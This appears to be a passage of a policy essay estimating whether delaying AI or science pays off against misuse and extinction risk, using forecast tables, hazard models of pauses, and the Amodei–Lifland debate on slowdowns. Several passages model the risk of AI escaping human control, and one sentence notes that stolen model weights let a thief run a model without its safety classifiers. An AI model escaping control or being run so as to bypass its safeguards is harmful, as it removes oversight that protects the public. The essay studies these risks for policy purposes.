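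This result is fairly robust. If the perils would otherwise begin next year instead of in fifteen years, the break-even in the simpler model falls only from 0.15% to 0.13%. Only a much larger error in the forecasts, or in the estimated benefits of science, would reverse the conclusion.

Clancy estimates the benefits of science in general, so the break-even doesn't show that delaying AI would be a mistake. If a year of AI progress did twice as much for income and health, the break-even would be twice as high. For some kinds of misuse, though, the risk is far below the break-even. Righetti's central estimate for lone biological attackers with AI's help is 14,000 expected deaths a year, or less than 0.0002% per person. Even if a year of AI progress were worth only a hundredth as much as a year of science, those deaths alone would not justify giving it up.

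Delaying science may also be the wrong way to prevent AI misuse. Clancy considers the possibility that scientists have already published the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and that AI will eventually let more people use it. In that case, pausing biology research would sacrifice future treatments without postponing the danger. Postponing the danger would require delaying AI or the spread of dangerous models.

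### If extinction is possible

The case for delay is much stronger if a catastrophe could end humanity. A year's delay then avoids a year's extinction risk, so its added benefit is roughly that risk multiplied by the value of the future. Clancy measures that value in years of the whole world's present welfare. The ranges below come from the two ways he accounts for health.

| Forecast | Annual extinction risk | Delay pays if the future is worth more than |
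|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.023% | 95 to 472 years |
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 18,967 to 90,964 years |

Whether the future is valuable enough to meet these thresholds depends partly on the time-of-perils hypothesis. In Thorstad's simplest model, a constant existential risk of 20% a century makes the future worth 400 years like the present. At that value, whether delay is worthwhile on the experts' forecast depends on how Clancy models health. If the risk falls to 1% a century after the perils, the future is worth 9,900 years, and delay is worthwhile on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. If it falls to 0.1%, the future is worth 99,900 years, which is just enough to make delay worthwhile on either forecast. This assumes that future centuries are about as valuable as ours.

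Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower extinction risks. Among the experts, the fifth who did this best put the risk from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 32%. He also notes that the participants most worried about AI gave a much higher chance of disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. In a 2014 study, experts' mid-range estimates implied that the groups they considered would carry out 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one happened.

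This evidence is not decisive, because someone can understand other people's opinions without being right about the world, and a prediction about a handful of attacks is poor evidence about extinction. Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth. Even if the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger does not depend on further science and a 50% chance that faster science could help end it. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth its extinction risk.

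A 6% chance could still outweigh everything else in the calculation if the future is valuable enough. Clancy doesn't rely on that argument because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends speeding up science in general and separately funding work that reduces its dangers. This makes sense when the benefits and dangers can be separated, but a new AI model can bring both at once.

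### What happens during a pause

Li Gan's models of frontier AI concern the loss of human control, not misuse, but they help to explain why a pause doesn't stop all risk. In Gan's model of competing companies, the hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. A pause reduces the speed to zero, which removes the step risk of training stronger models. The state risk from models already in use continues, but it falls as researchers learn more about safety.

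In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces later hazards by 64%. If the state hazard is 1% a month when a year-long pause begins, the pause adds a risk of about 7%, compared with 11% if researchers learned nothing. The pause lowers the total risk only if the risk still to come would exceed about 11% without it. If safety research achieves nothing and there is no step risk, slowing down raises the total risk because it only lengthens the dangerous period.

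A longer programme can do much better on these assumptions. In Gan's model, a single company first devotes its computers to safety research and then resumes development. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late can repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. One version reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but also reduces the value of the company's services to customers over five years by 13%. These percentages are illustrations rather than predictions, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

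One company can't achieve this reduction for the whole industry, because in the competition model, when a single company slows down, its rivals slow down by less. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, so the model predicts that they will keep racing.

Countries face a similar problem. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival country six months behind needs about a year to catch up if the leader stops. The two can pause together, but their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster one could overtake the other by secretly breaking the agreement. In the paper's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

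For misuse, the equivalent of safety knowledge is everything that makes attacks harder, such as software fixes, DNA screening and vaccines. A pause in training stronger models would prevent new abilities, but attackers would keep the models they already had. The hazard could rise during the pause as dangerous models spread to more people. A pause is therefore much more useful before an ability spreads than afterwards.

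Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which gives it more time to secure its weights and improve alignment. Rojas reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security. Securing the weights would also help prevent misuse, since a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's classifiers.

The delay will probably have little effect, because other research at the company continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If defences stayed on schedule, three fewer days at 1.25% a year would lower the ten-year risk by about 0.01 percentage points. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to improve its successors.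 Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. On the same assumptions, a five-month delay would lower the ten-year risk by just under half a percentage point.

Amodei favours slowing down but opposes a full pause, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Their disagreement is mainly about AI escaping human control. For misuse, a shorter delay could be enough if people already know how to build the missing defences.

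### Safeguards that outlast the danger

A safeguard that is justified during the window may not be worth keeping afterwards. The survey's safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. If better defences later lowered the risk without these safeguards to 0.3%, and the safeguards still removed two-thirds of it, they would cut it by only 0.2 points, while people with legitimate uses for the models would face the same restrictions.

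It may also be hard to tell when the danger has passed, because effective safeguards make the risk look low. One answer is to let restrictions expire unless lawmakers renew them, and to relax them first for users who have the most to gain. But attackers may be waiting for restrictions to be relaxed.

Restricting who can use the strongest models also concentrates power in a few companies and governments. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak. The order in June showed how quickly a government can cut off access to a model.

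The danger from such power could exceed the existential risk it removes. By the experts' forecasts, engineered pathogens have about a 0.23% chance of causing extinction over ten years. Controls that eliminated this risk but had a greater chance of producing a permanent tyranny would increase existential risk overall. This is a reason to prefer measures such as DNA screening, which protect people without giving anyone control over the most capable AI. The controls might still be worth adopting, though, because they could prevent epidemics that kill millions.
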